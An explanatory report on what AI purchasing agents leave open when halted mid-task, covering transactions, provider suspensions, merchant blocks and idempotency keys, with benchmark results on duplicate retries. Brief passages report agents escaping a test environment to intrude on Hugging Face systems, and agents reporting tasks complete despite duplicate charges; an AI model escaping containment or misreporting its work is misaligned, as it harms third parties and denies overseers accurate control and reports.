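# Orphaned commitments when AI agents are halted mid-task

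## What an AI agent leaves open when it stops

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. Some agents write code or answer customers, and others spend money. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, which could compare products and buy goods through a web browser. An agent that buys, books or trades for somebody takes on obligations to airlines, banks and other companies. Those obligations remain if the agent stops halfway through a task, so a hotel still has the booking and an exchange still has the order.

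A halt is any event that stops an AI agent before it finishes its task, whoever or whatever causes it. For example, the company that supplies the model may suspend service, a payment network may block an account, or a machine may crash. In all the halts discussed here, the agent does stop, and the difficulty lies in the commitments it has left with other people.

### The agent loop

An agent's model only produces text. A second program, the harness, turns that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer for the user or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command. If it returns a tool request, the harness runs the tool,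 appends the result to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This can repeat for hundreds of tool calls before the model returns a final answer. For a purchasing agent, the tool might be an airline's booking system, and the airline's reply, if one arrives, is added as text to the next prompt.

The model doesn't have to remember anything between requests, because Codex resends the conversation with each one. OpenAI's interface has an option to refer back to an earlier response, but Codex doesn't use it, partly so that OpenAI can serve customers who want none of their data stored. The only information about the task available to the model is therefore in the latest prompt, and only while it produces one reply. The harness keeps the running record, while the bookings, balances and orders are stored on the computers of the airline, the bank or the exchange. Chan and colleagues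 similarly treat the model, its memory and the program around it as the agent, and tools and counterparties as part of its environment.

An agent can stop in quite different ways. If the model provider cuts off service, the harness still has the transcript but has no model to choose the next step. If the machine running the harness fails, the transcript may be lost too. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes an older, fragile design and a newer, sturdier one. In the older design, the run was lost if its container, the sealed-off environment in which the agent worked, failed. In the newer one, a separate log keeps every model call, tool call and result, so the operator can reconstruct the whole run.

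Even a surviving transcript may be incomplete. Codex receives the model's reasoning as a short readable summary plus an encrypted block, which OpenAI's servers decrypt when Codex sends it back. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can read at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter list, part of which is also encrypted. Someone reading the transcript after the provider has cut the service could see what the agent bought and perhaps one line on why. If only the shortened version exists, they might not see even that. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information from one task to the next, warns of a related loss. A condensed memory can perform well on general recall but lack the exact date or identifier, such as a booking reference, that a later action needs.

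### Commitments and orphans

A commitment is an obligation, reservation or exposure that an agent has created outside itself and that persists when the agent stops. Examples include a hotel booking and a holding of foreign currency that gains or loses value each day. After a halt, a commitment is orphaned if it is still open and nobody is acting to complete or cancel it. If an employee finds the booking and calls the hotel about it, the booking is no longer orphaned, even though the agent is still halted.

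The commitments an agent leaves open are meant to outlast it. Chan and colleagues class escrow payments and legal contracts as commitment devices, mechanisms that hold a party to its promise. They also point out that when a device works by altering the agent itself, the user can escape it by shutting the agent down. A seller dealing with a stranger's software wants a promise that will survive a shutdown. A deposit held by somebody else provides one, but it also makes a halted task harder to clean up after.

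The agent may keep a list of what it has undertaken, which Ding and colleagues call a task ledger. It records jobs in progress, deadlines, dependencies and half-finished steps. A halt freezes the ledger while the airline and the hotel keep updating their own records, so the ledger goes out of date. An agent that resumes directly from its last entry could then make either of two errors that Ding and colleagues identify with this kind of ledger. It may treat a cancelled job as live, or return to an obligation whose preconditions have since changed.

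### Why a hotel does not roll back

Database designers faced a version of this problem decades ago. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes a transaction as a group of actions that either all take effect or have no effect, a property called atomicity.

Suppose a bank moves $640 between two accounts in the same database. The first account falls from $5,000 to $4,360, and the database writes both figures to a log that will survive a crash. Then the power fails before the second account receives the money. On restart, a recovery program finds no log entry marking the transaction as complete, so it restores the first account to $5,000. If the power had failed just after the database wrote that entry, which Gray calls the commit record, the program would have used the log to restore any missing part of the transfer, so no money disappears in either case.

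This works because the database controls every record it has to restore. It also hides unfinished changes, usually by locking the records, so that nobody acts on a figure that is later undone.

An agent booking a hotel room has neither advantage. In 1981, Gray described nearly the same case, in which a human travel agent arranges flights, a car and a room for a customer. The customer thinks of the trip as a single transaction, but the hotel treats its part as a complete transaction and finishes it in its own system. If the trip falls through, the travel agent cannot restore the old value in the hotel's database and can only request a cancellation. The cancellation is a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets an earlier completed one. Gray traced the idea to contract law, where the parties to a bad but lawful deal cannot simply annul it and have to adjust it with another deal.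 By the time the cancellation arrives, the hotel may have turned other guests away because of the booking.

Longer locks would not fix the arrangement. The transactions Gray saw in airlines and banks lasted a second or two, and he expected trouble from those in travel or insurance that might last days or weeks. He proposed holding locks only while a transaction is actively making changes, and accepting that other people will see its half-finished results in between. A hotel would probably not agree to anything stricter, because freezing its rooms until a stranger's agent had finished comparing freight carriers would leave many of them empty.

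The commit point is the moment after which the sender of an action can no longer withdraw it on its own. Inside one database, a whole group of steps can share a single commit point. Booking a business trip involves at least one for every company, each inside that company's own system. If the agent is halted between these points, some steps are binding and others have not begun. It may also be unclear which are which, because the agent receives confirmation only after the commit point has passed, if at all. According to *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), one of the main ways agents fail is that they cannot tell partial effects from committed work after a restart.

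### Which effects can wait, and which can be reversed

The harm a halt does depends on the kind of effect each step has had. Gray distinguished actions that a system can undo from "real" actions that it cannot, such as dispensing cash, and proposed delaying the real ones until the transaction commits. Mohammadi and colleagues, whose Atomix is a software layer between agents and their tools, ask whether an effect can wait and, separately, whether anyone can reverse it and what reversing it would take. For a halt, this gives four cases.

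| Effect | Example | What a halt leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Deferrable | A confirmation email still in the outbox | Nothing outside the agent, though the recipient goes on waiting |
| Reversible free of charge | A hotel reservation with free cancellation | A live booking that somebody has to remember to cancel |
| Reversible at a cost | A refundable ticket with a cancellation fee | A live ticket, and a fee for giving it up |
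| Irreversible | A non-refundable ticket | A finished purchase, of use only if somebody travels |

An agent can't defer every action, because it often has to act in order to learn anything. In Mohammadi and colleagues' running example, a travel task, the agent has to make the calls before it can assess prices and availability. Deferral also doesn't make an action reversible. An email can wait in the outbox indefinitely, but nobody can recall it once it has been sent. For such irreversible effects, Mohammadi and colleagues want an explicit gate before the action, such as a person's approval.

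The classes are less fixed than they look in a table. In Atomix, the connector written for each tool determines the class of its effects, so a mistake in the connector affects every agent that uses the tool. The terms can also change. Free cancellation of a reservation often ends on a set date, and an agent that is off on that date loses the option without having done anything. Positions in financial markets don't fit well into any of the four classes. The owner can usually sell, but at a price nobody knows in advance, so undoing the purchase might bring a small gain or a large loss.

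Some industries have ways to undo transactions. Chan and colleagues note that banks can void fraudulent ones, but that sellers have reason to resist more of this because demand is harder to predict when sales can be undone. Research on agents has paid little attention to rollback, even though agent products now make purchases. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, only 27, or about 6%, expose any rollback mechanism. They describe their collection as a scoped map, not a complete count, and it would not include unpublished systems that companies have built for themselves.

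### The trade-fair example

A furniture maker that keeps its accounts in dollars wants to show its work at a trade fair in the euro area. The company gives an agent a budget and asks it to arrange the stand. The agent halts partway through, leaving five things open.

1. The flight. The agent has sent an airline a request to buy a $640 non-refundable ticket and has had no reply. This is an in-flight request: the sender does not know whether the airline received it, issued a ticket or charged for one.
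2. The hotel. There is a $1,200 authorization hold on the company's card. The card's issuer has reserved that amount, and the hotel has not yet collected it.
3. The stand design. The agent has put $2,000 into escrow, where a third party or a program holds money until a stated condition is met or a deadline passes. The deposit is in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of one dollar, and the design is due in five days.
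4. The currency. To cover the fair's costs, the agent has bought €50,000 in the futures market, where traders fix a price today for an exchange at a later date. It also has a resting order there, an instruction that waits at the exchange until another trader accepts it or it is cancelled or expires.
5. The other agents. One acts for the carrier that will bring the furniture, and another for the builder who will put up the stand. Both are waiting for the furniture maker's agent to confirm.

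None of the other companies can see the whole arrangement. The airline has at most a record of a ticket, and the designer has a record of a deposit. All five items appear together only in the furniture maker's transcript, if it has survived.

The sections below test each item against halts of ten minutes, 15 hours and 18 days. Ten minutes represents a brief interruption, and the two longer periods come from real cases described in the next section.

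## Where agents get cut off, and what keeps running

The furniture maker's agent depends on several companies. Besides the model and the harness, it needs websites that will sell to it, a bank that will pay, and a machine to run on, which may belong to a cloud company. Each of these companies can stop a different part of the agent.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines how the law has handled stopping escalators, chemical plants and railways, and what it would take to do the same for AI agents. An agent's activity runs through models, tools, cloud services, the company that deploys it and the systems it acts on. No single party controls all of these, so a stop at one point may leave work running at another. Perez is mainly concerned with dangerous systems that keep running. The more ordinary problem with a purchasing agent is that whoever stops it usually cannot see its open commitments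 to other parties, let alone close them.

| Where the halt happens | Who controls it | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that serves the model, subject to government orders | The model's replies, so nothing chooses the next step | The harness, any programs it has started, and all outside commitments |
| Harness | The agent's owner, or the vendor that runs the software | New prompts and new tool calls | Programs that outlive the harness, scheduled jobs, and requests that others have accepted |
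| Cloud host | The company that rents out the machine | The harness and everything else on that machine | Work on other machines, and all outside commitments |
| Website or merchant | The site's owner, and any firm that filters its traffic | The agent's access to that site | The agent, its business elsewhere, and orders the site has accepted |
| Bank or payment network | The bank, card issuer or network | New payments, access to the account, or both | The agent, and whatever it has already promised to pay |

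One company can appear in several rows. Amazon rents out machines, resells Anthropic's models and runs a shop, so it could stop an agent in three of these places.

Perez also separates stops by method. A hard stop revokes the agent's identity and authorizations, a soft stop cuts back its permissions or its access to tools, and some proposals would build stops into computer chips. Taking away access can keep an agent from undoing its open commitments. If the furniture maker withdraws the agent's login at the hotel's booking site, the agent can't book more rooms there or cancel the one it has already booked.

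### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access to it for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only a small group of partners could use. The directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company disagreed that this justified a recall, but complied.

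The order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended both models for all users because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An American furniture maker would have lost its agent too. Sparing agents that were halfway through a purchase would have been no easier, since Anthropic would first have had to identify them.

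Willison (2026), a software developer, recorded when he lost access to Fable 5 by running a script that sent it a one-word greeting about once a minute. At 9:01 pm he had already read Anthropic's statement and still had access. The script got its last reply at 9:57 pm. At 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the directive, it got an error message saying that Fable 5 was not available and that he should use Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. Other customers may have lost access earlier or later.

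Anyone who happened to be reading Anthropic's website on Friday evening had at least an hour's warning, but in the euro area, where the trade fair is, it was almost four o'clock on Saturday morning. The furniture maker may have had nobody watching the agent, and the hotel and the stand designer had no reason to follow news about an AI model they weren't using.

Willison's script opened a new exchange each time. An agent also sends a new request for every step, so one in the middle of a task would presumably have met the same error at its next step. His log doesn't show what happened to replies that the model was still writing at 9:59 pm. This matters because a harness may misread a reply that breaks off. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) reports this problem in Crewroom, a desktop harness that Joshi built. When a reply ended without the usual marker that it was finished, Crewroom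 displayed and stored it as complete. If the model had written that the hotel was too expensive but was cut off before requesting a cancellation, the transcript would contain what looks like a finished answer, and no cancellation. Joshi also lists the opposite error, in which a harness runs a tool request that the model had only half written.

The suspension also affected customers who used Anthropic's models through other companies. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a copy of the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from every version of Copilot, its programming assistant. A model provider is a chokepoint because many agents depend on it, so one decision there stops them all. The AWS notice dealt only with access to the two models, however,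 and a harness on a rented AWS machine would have kept running but been unable to call Fable 5.

Fable 5 was off for 18 days. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the model worldwide on its own services on 1 July, as Bove (2026) also reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The length of the halt depended on the customer. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 earlier, after government approval on 26 June. When it announced the return, Anthropic promised customers using Fable 5 through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft only that access would follow as quickly as possible. No customer could have known any of these dates on 12 June, because Anthropic said in its first statement only that it was working to restore access.

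When the service came back, Anthropic had added a stricter safety filter that passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the filter blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. A purchasing agent would probably trigger it less often than a programming agent, but might occasionally do so if it writes small programs to compare freight prices.

### When another model takes over

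The other Claude models kept working throughout. GitHub listed Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 as unaffected, and Anthropic recommended Opus 4.8 in its error message. A harness with a second model available could therefore have resumed work soon after the halt instead of waiting 18 days.

Cursor, a program for writing software with agents, has made a switch of this sort without the user asking for it. In a thread on the company's forum, *[Bug] I select Fable in new Agent but get Composer instead*, a user reported choosing Fable 5 for a new agent and getting another model. A reply explained that Fable 5 was unavailable and that Cursor was sending such requests to Composer 2.5. The switch was a nuisance in that case, but it would be more serious with €50,000 of currency open and a ticket request unanswered, because the new model would have to decide what to do about purchases it had not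 made.

How well a successor could do this depends partly on what the harness gives it. In one design Joshi describes, a harness switching to a backup model keeps every tool request and its result, but drops the first model's private reasoning if the backup comes from a different family. Like a person reading the transcript, the new model might then see that the first agent bought the euros, but not whether it meant to hold them until the fair or sell them sooner. Joshi wants the harness to label every reply a backup model writes, so the furniture maker would at least know that a different model is now managing the budget.

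### Belo and the loss of an account

On 18 April Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, a Latin American company that offers international transfers, currency exchange and prepaid cards. Mint based its account of the case on posts by Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina. Anthropic's notice cited many signals of conduct against its usage policy but didn't specify the signals or the violation. Molina complained that the only way to appeal was to fill in an online form.

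Molina announced that the accounts were back more than 15 hours after his first post, which had spread widely, so the halt itself lasted somewhat longer than that. He called the suspension an apparent false positive. In its email, Anthropic said it had investigated the appeal, and it apologised for the inconvenience. Molina partly credited the publicity. It is impossible to tell whether the appeal would have taken longer without it, but a furniture maker with fewer followers might not get as fast a response.

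Belo lost more than Fable 5's users did because its whole account was suspended, not just one model. When only a model is suspended, customers keep access to their accounts, the other models and, usually, their old conversations. Molina said his staff had lost their integrations, stored instructions and conversation histories, or at best had them on indefinite hold. Belo also had access to Google's Gemini, but switching to it would have meant leaving behind the conversation histories and connected processes.

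For the trade-fair task this is the worse kind of halt, even though it is much shorter. If the transcript is stored in the suspended account, the furniture maker loses the agent and its only full list of the five open items at once. The company would have to work out from card statements and emails that it has a hotel room, and it might not think to look for an order at a futures exchange. Keeping a copy of the transcript elsewhere would solve most of this and wouldn't require a second model.

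### Ten minutes can become longer

Most interruptions are far shorter than these. A provider may be overloaded for a few minutes, and whether that stops the agent depends on how long the harness keeps retrying.

Joshi's harness is meant to give up on a failing provider after about ten minutes if a person is watching, and after an hour or more if nobody is, but it also allows only five rounds of waiting. When Joshi simulated a provider that was overloaded on every request, the harness used up its five rounds and stopped after about 260 seconds, while the screen still showed the ten-minute deadline. In a ten-minute outage, the agent would therefore halt before the provider recovered and stay halted until somebody noticed and restarted it, which could take two days over a weekend. If a harness keeps retrying for an hour, however, prices and room offers may have changed by the time it resumes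 the task.

### Blocks by merchants and banks

A merchant can stop an agent even when its model and harness are working. Several large companies were doing so in autumn 2026, according to the Argentine news site Infobae, which summarised reporting by The Verge. Delta Air Lines prevents AI assistants from booking tickets for their users. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab confirmed that they keep AI agents out of customers' accounts for security reasons. Amazon told Meta that continued access by Meta's assistant, Muse, violated Amazon's site policies. Users of Muse and of rival assistants from xAI, OpenAI and Instinct said tasks that used to work had begun to fail on some sites, including Amtrak's and Cars.com.

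Such a block has almost the opposite effect of the Fable 5 suspension. The agent can still reason, keep its records, tell its user what has happened, cancel the hotel and sell the euros, but it can't deal with the company that blocked it. If an airline blocks the agent after selling it a ticket, the ticket remains valid but the agent can't change it. The furniture maker can still log in to the airline's site without the agent, provided the agent has passed on the booking reference.

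The banks' measures concern access to accounts, but an agent can pay a merchant with a card number without logging in at the bank. An agent locked out of the account could therefore keep spending while unable to check whether a payment had left it. For the $640 flight, where the airline hasn't replied, the account would be one of the obvious places to check.

An agent that is still running can also create new problems. If one airline shuts it out, it may buy a seat from another while the first is still processing its request. A provider's halt would have prevented the second purchase, but also anything useful the agent might have done. Which of the two halts is worse for the furniture maker depends on whether the agent treats an unanswered request as possibly successful.

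An agent may not detect that it has been blocked, because the result may look much like an ordinary fault. Amazon's objection to Muse is explicit, but many sites have general defences against automated traffic. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems, told The Verge that agents set off defences meant for bots, fraudsters and hackers. Permission from the merchant doesn't reliably help. Meta has an agreement with Walmart that lets Muse shop there, but several users still reported trouble completing purchases.

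When an agent is blocked, its owner may be the last to find out. Perez describes an extreme example from July 2026. Agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI traced them to its own test four days later. That case was an attack. In an ordinary purchase, a merchant with a paid order at least has the customer's name, but a merchant that blocks an agent before checkout may have nobody to notify.

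Blocks of this kind can last indefinitely. Amazon blocked the AI company Perplexity's automated shopping feature in 2025 and then sued. A judge ordered Perplexity to stop, an appeals court reversed the order in August 2026, and Amazon filed an amended complaint. Yelp admits agents that pay for a data licence, and Meta has negotiated access to several retailers. An agent might regain access through a contract or a court ruling, but neither is likely to come before a trade fair. Waiting can make sense when the provider is down for ten minutes, and perhaps for 15 hours, but a person should take over the booking if the merchant has decided to block the agent.

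### No reports of stranded purchases

Anthropic's two posts on Fable 5 and Mint's report on Belo don't mention any purchase, booking or payment that the suspension left half finished. Infobae's account of Walmart customers comes closest, but it doesn't say that any of them paid without receiving the goods.

There were probably few such cases. Fable 5 had been public for three days, which is little time to put a new model in charge of a company's purchasing, and GitHub described it as a model for long programming and knowledge-work tasks. Belo handles other people's money, but Mint describes the damage as internal, with work interrupted because staff lost a tool they used every day.

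Cases could also have occurred without anyone connecting them to the halt. Anthropic can see the requests that reach its model, but not a hotel's reservations. The hotel sees an ordinary no-show, and the agent's owner may pay a $200 fee and forget about it. Research on AI incidents has mostly examined other questions. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of harm from AI systems by what had stopped the system, who had stopped it and, if nothing had, whether anything could have. Perez found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis, but did not look for obligations left behind after a successful stop.

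The lack of reports could therefore mean that there were no losses or that there were some small ones. It would be a poor guide to the next suspension if many companies were by then using the suspended model to run purchasing agents.

### What continues after the stop

The most obvious things left running are programs the agent has started. When a harness runs a command, the operating system creates a child process, a separate program that can continue after the harness stops monitoring it. Suppose the furniture maker's agent had written a short program to buy euros whenever the price fell below a set level. Because that program doesn't need the model, it would keep buying after Anthropic suspended the model at 9:59 pm. By morning the holding could be larger than €50,000, with no record of the increase in the transcript.

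A stop inside the harness should end such a program, but may not. Joshi gave Crewroom a command with a three-second time limit. In the mode that runs a single task without a window, the harness told the model that the command had timed out. That report was false, because the command kept running and completed its effect, and the harness could not end the turn until 45 seconds had passed. An agent told that a payment had timed out might reasonably send it again.

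Joshi proposes that the harness either kill the command and report that it did so, or move it to the background and track it until it ends. Pressing the stop button should then kill the command and any programs it launched but spare background work from earlier turns, so the harness has to know which programs belong to which turn. If the connection to the provider drops in the middle of a reply, a command that the lost reply had already started can keep running under an identifier the model never received, so the model can't check on it.

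Crewroom's rule for stopping is that no new tool or request may start after a stop. Although tests for the core of that rule passed, Joshi marked the wider item on stopping as failed when checking the finished harness, because the scoring fails a whole item if any part fails. Of the 30 items, 11 held, 14 failed and five went untested. These are one builder's marks for one harness, and most of the checks used a scripted stand-in for the model provider. They show that the faults can occur even when a harness's author is looking for them, but not how common they are. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that in several widely used agent frameworks, too, an action can take effect after the framework has reported a cancellation or a timeout.

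Scheduled jobs are harder to spot because nothing is running when the halt occurs. An agent might schedule a job that pays the stand builder's latest invoice every Monday. If the job is an ordinary program, it will pay on the next Monday whether or not the model is available. If it needs the model, it will fail each Monday during an 18-day halt and resume on the first Monday after the model returns, by which time the company may have given up on the fair. Turning off the machine stops both kinds of job, at least until someone turns it back on.

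Delegated work continues if the other party can still act. Some harnesses let an agent start helper agents, and a helper that uses a different model would have survived the Fable 5 suspension and kept negotiating for a principal that had stopped responding. The carrier's agent and the stand builder's agent belong to other companies, and the furniture maker can't stop or restart them. If they too ran on Fable 5, all three agents would have halted together with none left waiting, but on other models both would have kept expecting a confirmation. Perez compares this to railways, where halting one train affects the others on the line.

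Finally, there are requests that somebody has already accepted. The resting order is at the exchange, the hotel's hold is with the card issuer, and the designer's deposit is in escrow. None of them needs a model, a harness or a machine belonging to the furniture maker, so halting any of those three leaves them unchanged. Each then follows the rules and timetable of the company that holds it.

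## Requests sent before the halt with no answer received

The $640 ticket differs from the other open items because the furniture maker doesn't know whether the purchase went through. The airline hasn't answered, and there are three possible explanations. The request may never have reached the airline, or may have reached it and failed. The airline may have issued the ticket and charged the card, but the confirmation was lost or arrived after the harness had stopped. Or the request may still be in the airline's queue, and the airline could issue the ticket a few minutes from now.

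If the request failed, somebody still has to buy the ticket. In the other two states, a second purchase wastes $640 because the ticket is non-refundable.

### Why another message doesn't settle it

The two generals' problem is a thought experiment about this kind of uncertainty. Two generals must attack at the same hour but can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. One proposes dawn but won't move without a confirmation. The other confirms but can't tell whether the confirmation arrived, so he wants an acknowledgement, and so on. No number of messages can make both generals certain that they will attack together. If any exchange could, there would be a shortest one that did. It would have to work even if the enemy captured the last messenger, so the generals could leave out his message and have a shorter exchange that worked, which is a contradiction.

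Buying a ticket is easier in one respect, because the airline and the agent don't have to act at the same moment. The airline can issue the ticket and the agent can find out later, provided the agent can ask again without buying a second ticket.

Computer scientists met this problem with remote procedure calls, in which a program on one machine runs a procedure on another. In Birrell and Nelson's (1984) system, a reply means that the procedure ran exactly once. If the caller gets an error instead, the procedure ran once or not at all, and the caller doesn't learn which. Lecture slides from the University of Washington class this as an "at most once" guarantee. Under an "at least once" guarantee, the caller's machine repeats the request until an answer comes, so the procedure may run several times. Oracle's *ONC+ RPC Developer's Guide* describes a system of this type, which relies on procedures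 that do no harm when repeated. For example, repeating a request to change a booked seat to 14C does no harm, but repeating a ticket purchase could buy a second ticket.

A buyer wants a purchase to happen exactly once. The sender can achieve this by repeating the request until an answer arrives, as long as the receiver recognises the repeats and performs only one of them. Senders usually attach an idempotency key, a label that marks every copy of the request as the same purchase.

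### How an idempotency key works

Suppose the airline's booking system accepts keys. The purchase then goes as follows.

1. Before sending anything, the harness generates a key, usually a long random string, and saves it with the details of the purchase.
2. It sends the request with the key attached.
3. The airline looks up the key, finds no earlier use of it, records it and issues the ticket.
4. The airline saves its reply next to the key and sends it, but the reply never arrives.
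5. The harness sends the same request again with the same key. The airline finds the key, checks that the details match, and returns the saved reply without issuing a second ticket.

The retry in step 5 is equally safe in the other two states. If the original request never arrived, the airline treats the repeat as the first request. If the original is still running, the airline temporarily refuses the repeat. Two large payment processors cover this last case in their documentation. Adyen's *API idempotency* lists an error code for it, and Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises waiting and retrying with the same key.

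The receiver has to store the key, the details of the request, whether the work has finished, and the reply. It should also save the key and the ticket in a single transaction of the kind Gray described. Otherwise a crash between the two writes could leave a ticket with no key, and a retry could then create a duplicate.

Companies respond differently to a retried request. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, a retry in Stripe's older v1 interface returns the first reply, even if that was an error. The retry still returns the old error even if Stripe has since repaired the failed operation and created the charge. PayPal returns the latest status. In its example, a request to collect $10.99 times out although the money has moved, and a retry with the same identifier shows the payment as completed.

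A halt can easily cause the sender to lose its key. If the harness kept the key only in working memory and then crashed, the restarted agent will generate a new key and buy a second ticket. Stripe therefore advises saving keys when a retry might follow a restart. It also suggests deriving the key from something like a shopping-cart number instead of generating it randomly. A furniture maker that used its own trip numbers to build keys could reconstruct a key even after losing the transcript, though it would still need to send the same request details.

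An idempotency key prevents duplicates only of the request it is attached to. When an airline charges a card through a payment processor, the processor's key covers the airline's request for payment but not the agent's request for a ticket. If the agent submits a web form twice, the airline may treat this as two orders and send the processor two valid charges with different keys. Agents that shop through a browser usually cannot attach their own key.

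### What 18 days does to a key

Receivers keep keys for very different lengths of time. Nuvei treats a repeated key as new after 15 minutes, according to its *idempotency support*. Amazon Pay promises in *Idempotency* to store keys indefinitely. Stripe's newer interface, v2, recognises repeats for 30 days, according to its *API v2 overview*. PayPal's subsidiary Braintree has the same 30-day limit.

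| Service | How long it recognises a key | After 10 minutes | After 15 hours | After 18 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuvei | 15 minutes | Yes, just | No | No |
| Stripe, v1 | At least 24 hours | Yes | Yes | No guarantee |
| Adyen | At least 7 days | Yes | Yes | No guarantee |
| Stripe, v2 | 30 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PayPal | Up to 45 days, depending on the interface | Probably | Probably | Depends on the interface |
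| Amazon Pay | Indefinitely | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A key's validity period starts at the original request, so part of it may have passed before the halt begins. A 15-minute key can also expire after a ten-minute outage if nobody restarts the harness promptly.

Once Stripe has removed a v1 key, a request that reuses it can go through as a new request. An agent that still trusted the key would get an ordinary success message, and the payment would be charged a second time. Stripe promises only a minimum time for keeping keys, so the sender can't know in advance whether an older key will still work. Stripe tells customers to stop retrying after 24 hours, with either the old key or a new one. Instead, they should look up the payment, inspect the request log, and check for webhooks, which are notices that Stripe sends to a customer's server when something happens. If that doesn't settle the matter,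 they should contact support before repeating anything. The agent's server may have been off when a webhook was sent, so a person should check the log as well.

Longer retention has a drawback after a long halt. If the first request failed, Stripe's v2 carries out the failed work when the repeat arrives. An agent that retried on day 18 would not pay twice, but it might buy a ticket nobody needs any more.

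### What agents do when no answer comes

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents repeat an action that has already happened or is about to happen. Li's benchmark, Limbo, simulates six services for billing, email, social media posts, support tickets, databases and software deployment. The full study covers nine models, three production harnesses and 25,930 runs. A program compared each run with a ledger of what the services had done, and counted a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent refunded it.

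The most relevant fault is the late commit. The agent gets a timeout, looks for the result and finds nothing, because the service doesn't carry out the request until 90 seconds after the agent sent it. In a variant, the delay ranges from 40 seconds to two hours. The table compares the 90-second version with faults that an immediate check can resolve, such as a lost reply.

| Model | Duplicates when a check could settle it | Duplicates when the request completed late |
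|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 (incomplete test) | 83% | 84% |

The gap between the two columns is large for most models, but the differences between neighbouring models may be noise. Astra's 25% has a 95% interval from 13% to 42%. The better models check before they retry, which works only if the result is already visible. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying still produced a duplicate, mostly because they had allowed for the delay in the service's search results but not for the delay in the request itself.

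Li also proves that no amount of checking can fully solve this. Until a ticket appears in the airline's records, the agent cannot distinguish a request the airline never received from one it will complete after a delay δ. If the agent is certain to obtain a ticket within a time T whenever the original request was lost, it must buy again by T in that case. It will do the same when the original is merely late, and will end up with two tickets if δ is longer than T plus λ, the lag before new tickets appear in a search. The airline could remove the problem by guaranteeing a limit on δ or by accepting keys. If it does neither, an agent that avoids any risk of buying two tickets must sometimes stop without one.

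In tests where every late request took 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking again got exactly one result in 99% of runs. With delays of up to two hours, even waiting an hour gave exactly one result in only 84% of runs, and the average run took about 50 minutes.

Keys worked better. When Li altered the services so that every action accepted a key, the agents attached one in 98% of runs, and duplicates from late requests fell from 61% to 9% across the four models tested. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate, partly because Li built the services to honour repeated keys perfectly. Of the 56 retries whose first request had no key, 68% produced a duplicate, as did both retries for which the agent had invented a new key. The finding about the agents is that most of them attach a key when the service accepts one and reuse it when they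 retry.

Limbo's agents ran without interruption and had the key in their transcript, whereas an agent that returns after a halt may have lost it. Limbo's longest delay was two hours, so it could not test what happens when a 24-hour key expires. Li also instructed the agents to perform every action exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six models, their duplicates from late requests rose from 58% to 71%. Many real users would not think to include such an instruction.

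The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so the furniture maker can't tell from its agent's final message whether it has one ticket or two. A harness that automatically retried timeouts without involving the model cut the share of runs with exactly one result from 72% to 50%.

### Permission to retry

An agent that retries without checking whether its first request went through sometimes gets the right result anyway. If the airline never received the first request, an agent that buys again ends up with one ticket, just as a careful agent would. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) therefore scores whether the agent was entitled to retry separately from the outcome.

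Their rule permits a retry in two situations. Either the same key, still valid and attached to the same request, prevents a second effect, or the evidence shows that the original attempt ended without an effect and can't produce one later. Formally, the second condition must hold in every state of the world consistent with what the agent has seen. A search that finds no ticket doesn't meet it, because the ticket may be late or the search out of date. In the simulator, an unprotected retry after such a search creates a duplicate in two of the three possible states, so it isn't permitted even if the agent happens to be in the third.

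Liu and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.6 Luna could recover from a timeout when a valid key was available. When the prompt contained no other key, Luna reused the valid one in all 40 trials. When the prompt also contained an invalid key labelled as a candidate recovery key, Luna used the valid key in 10 trials, retried with the invalid one in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. Replaying each of these decisions in all three states produced 41 correct, completed results, but 11 of them came from retries with the invalid key that succeeded by luck. When the invalid key had a neutral label, Luna chose correctly in 39 of 40 trials. The larger Sol and Terra models chose correctly every time.

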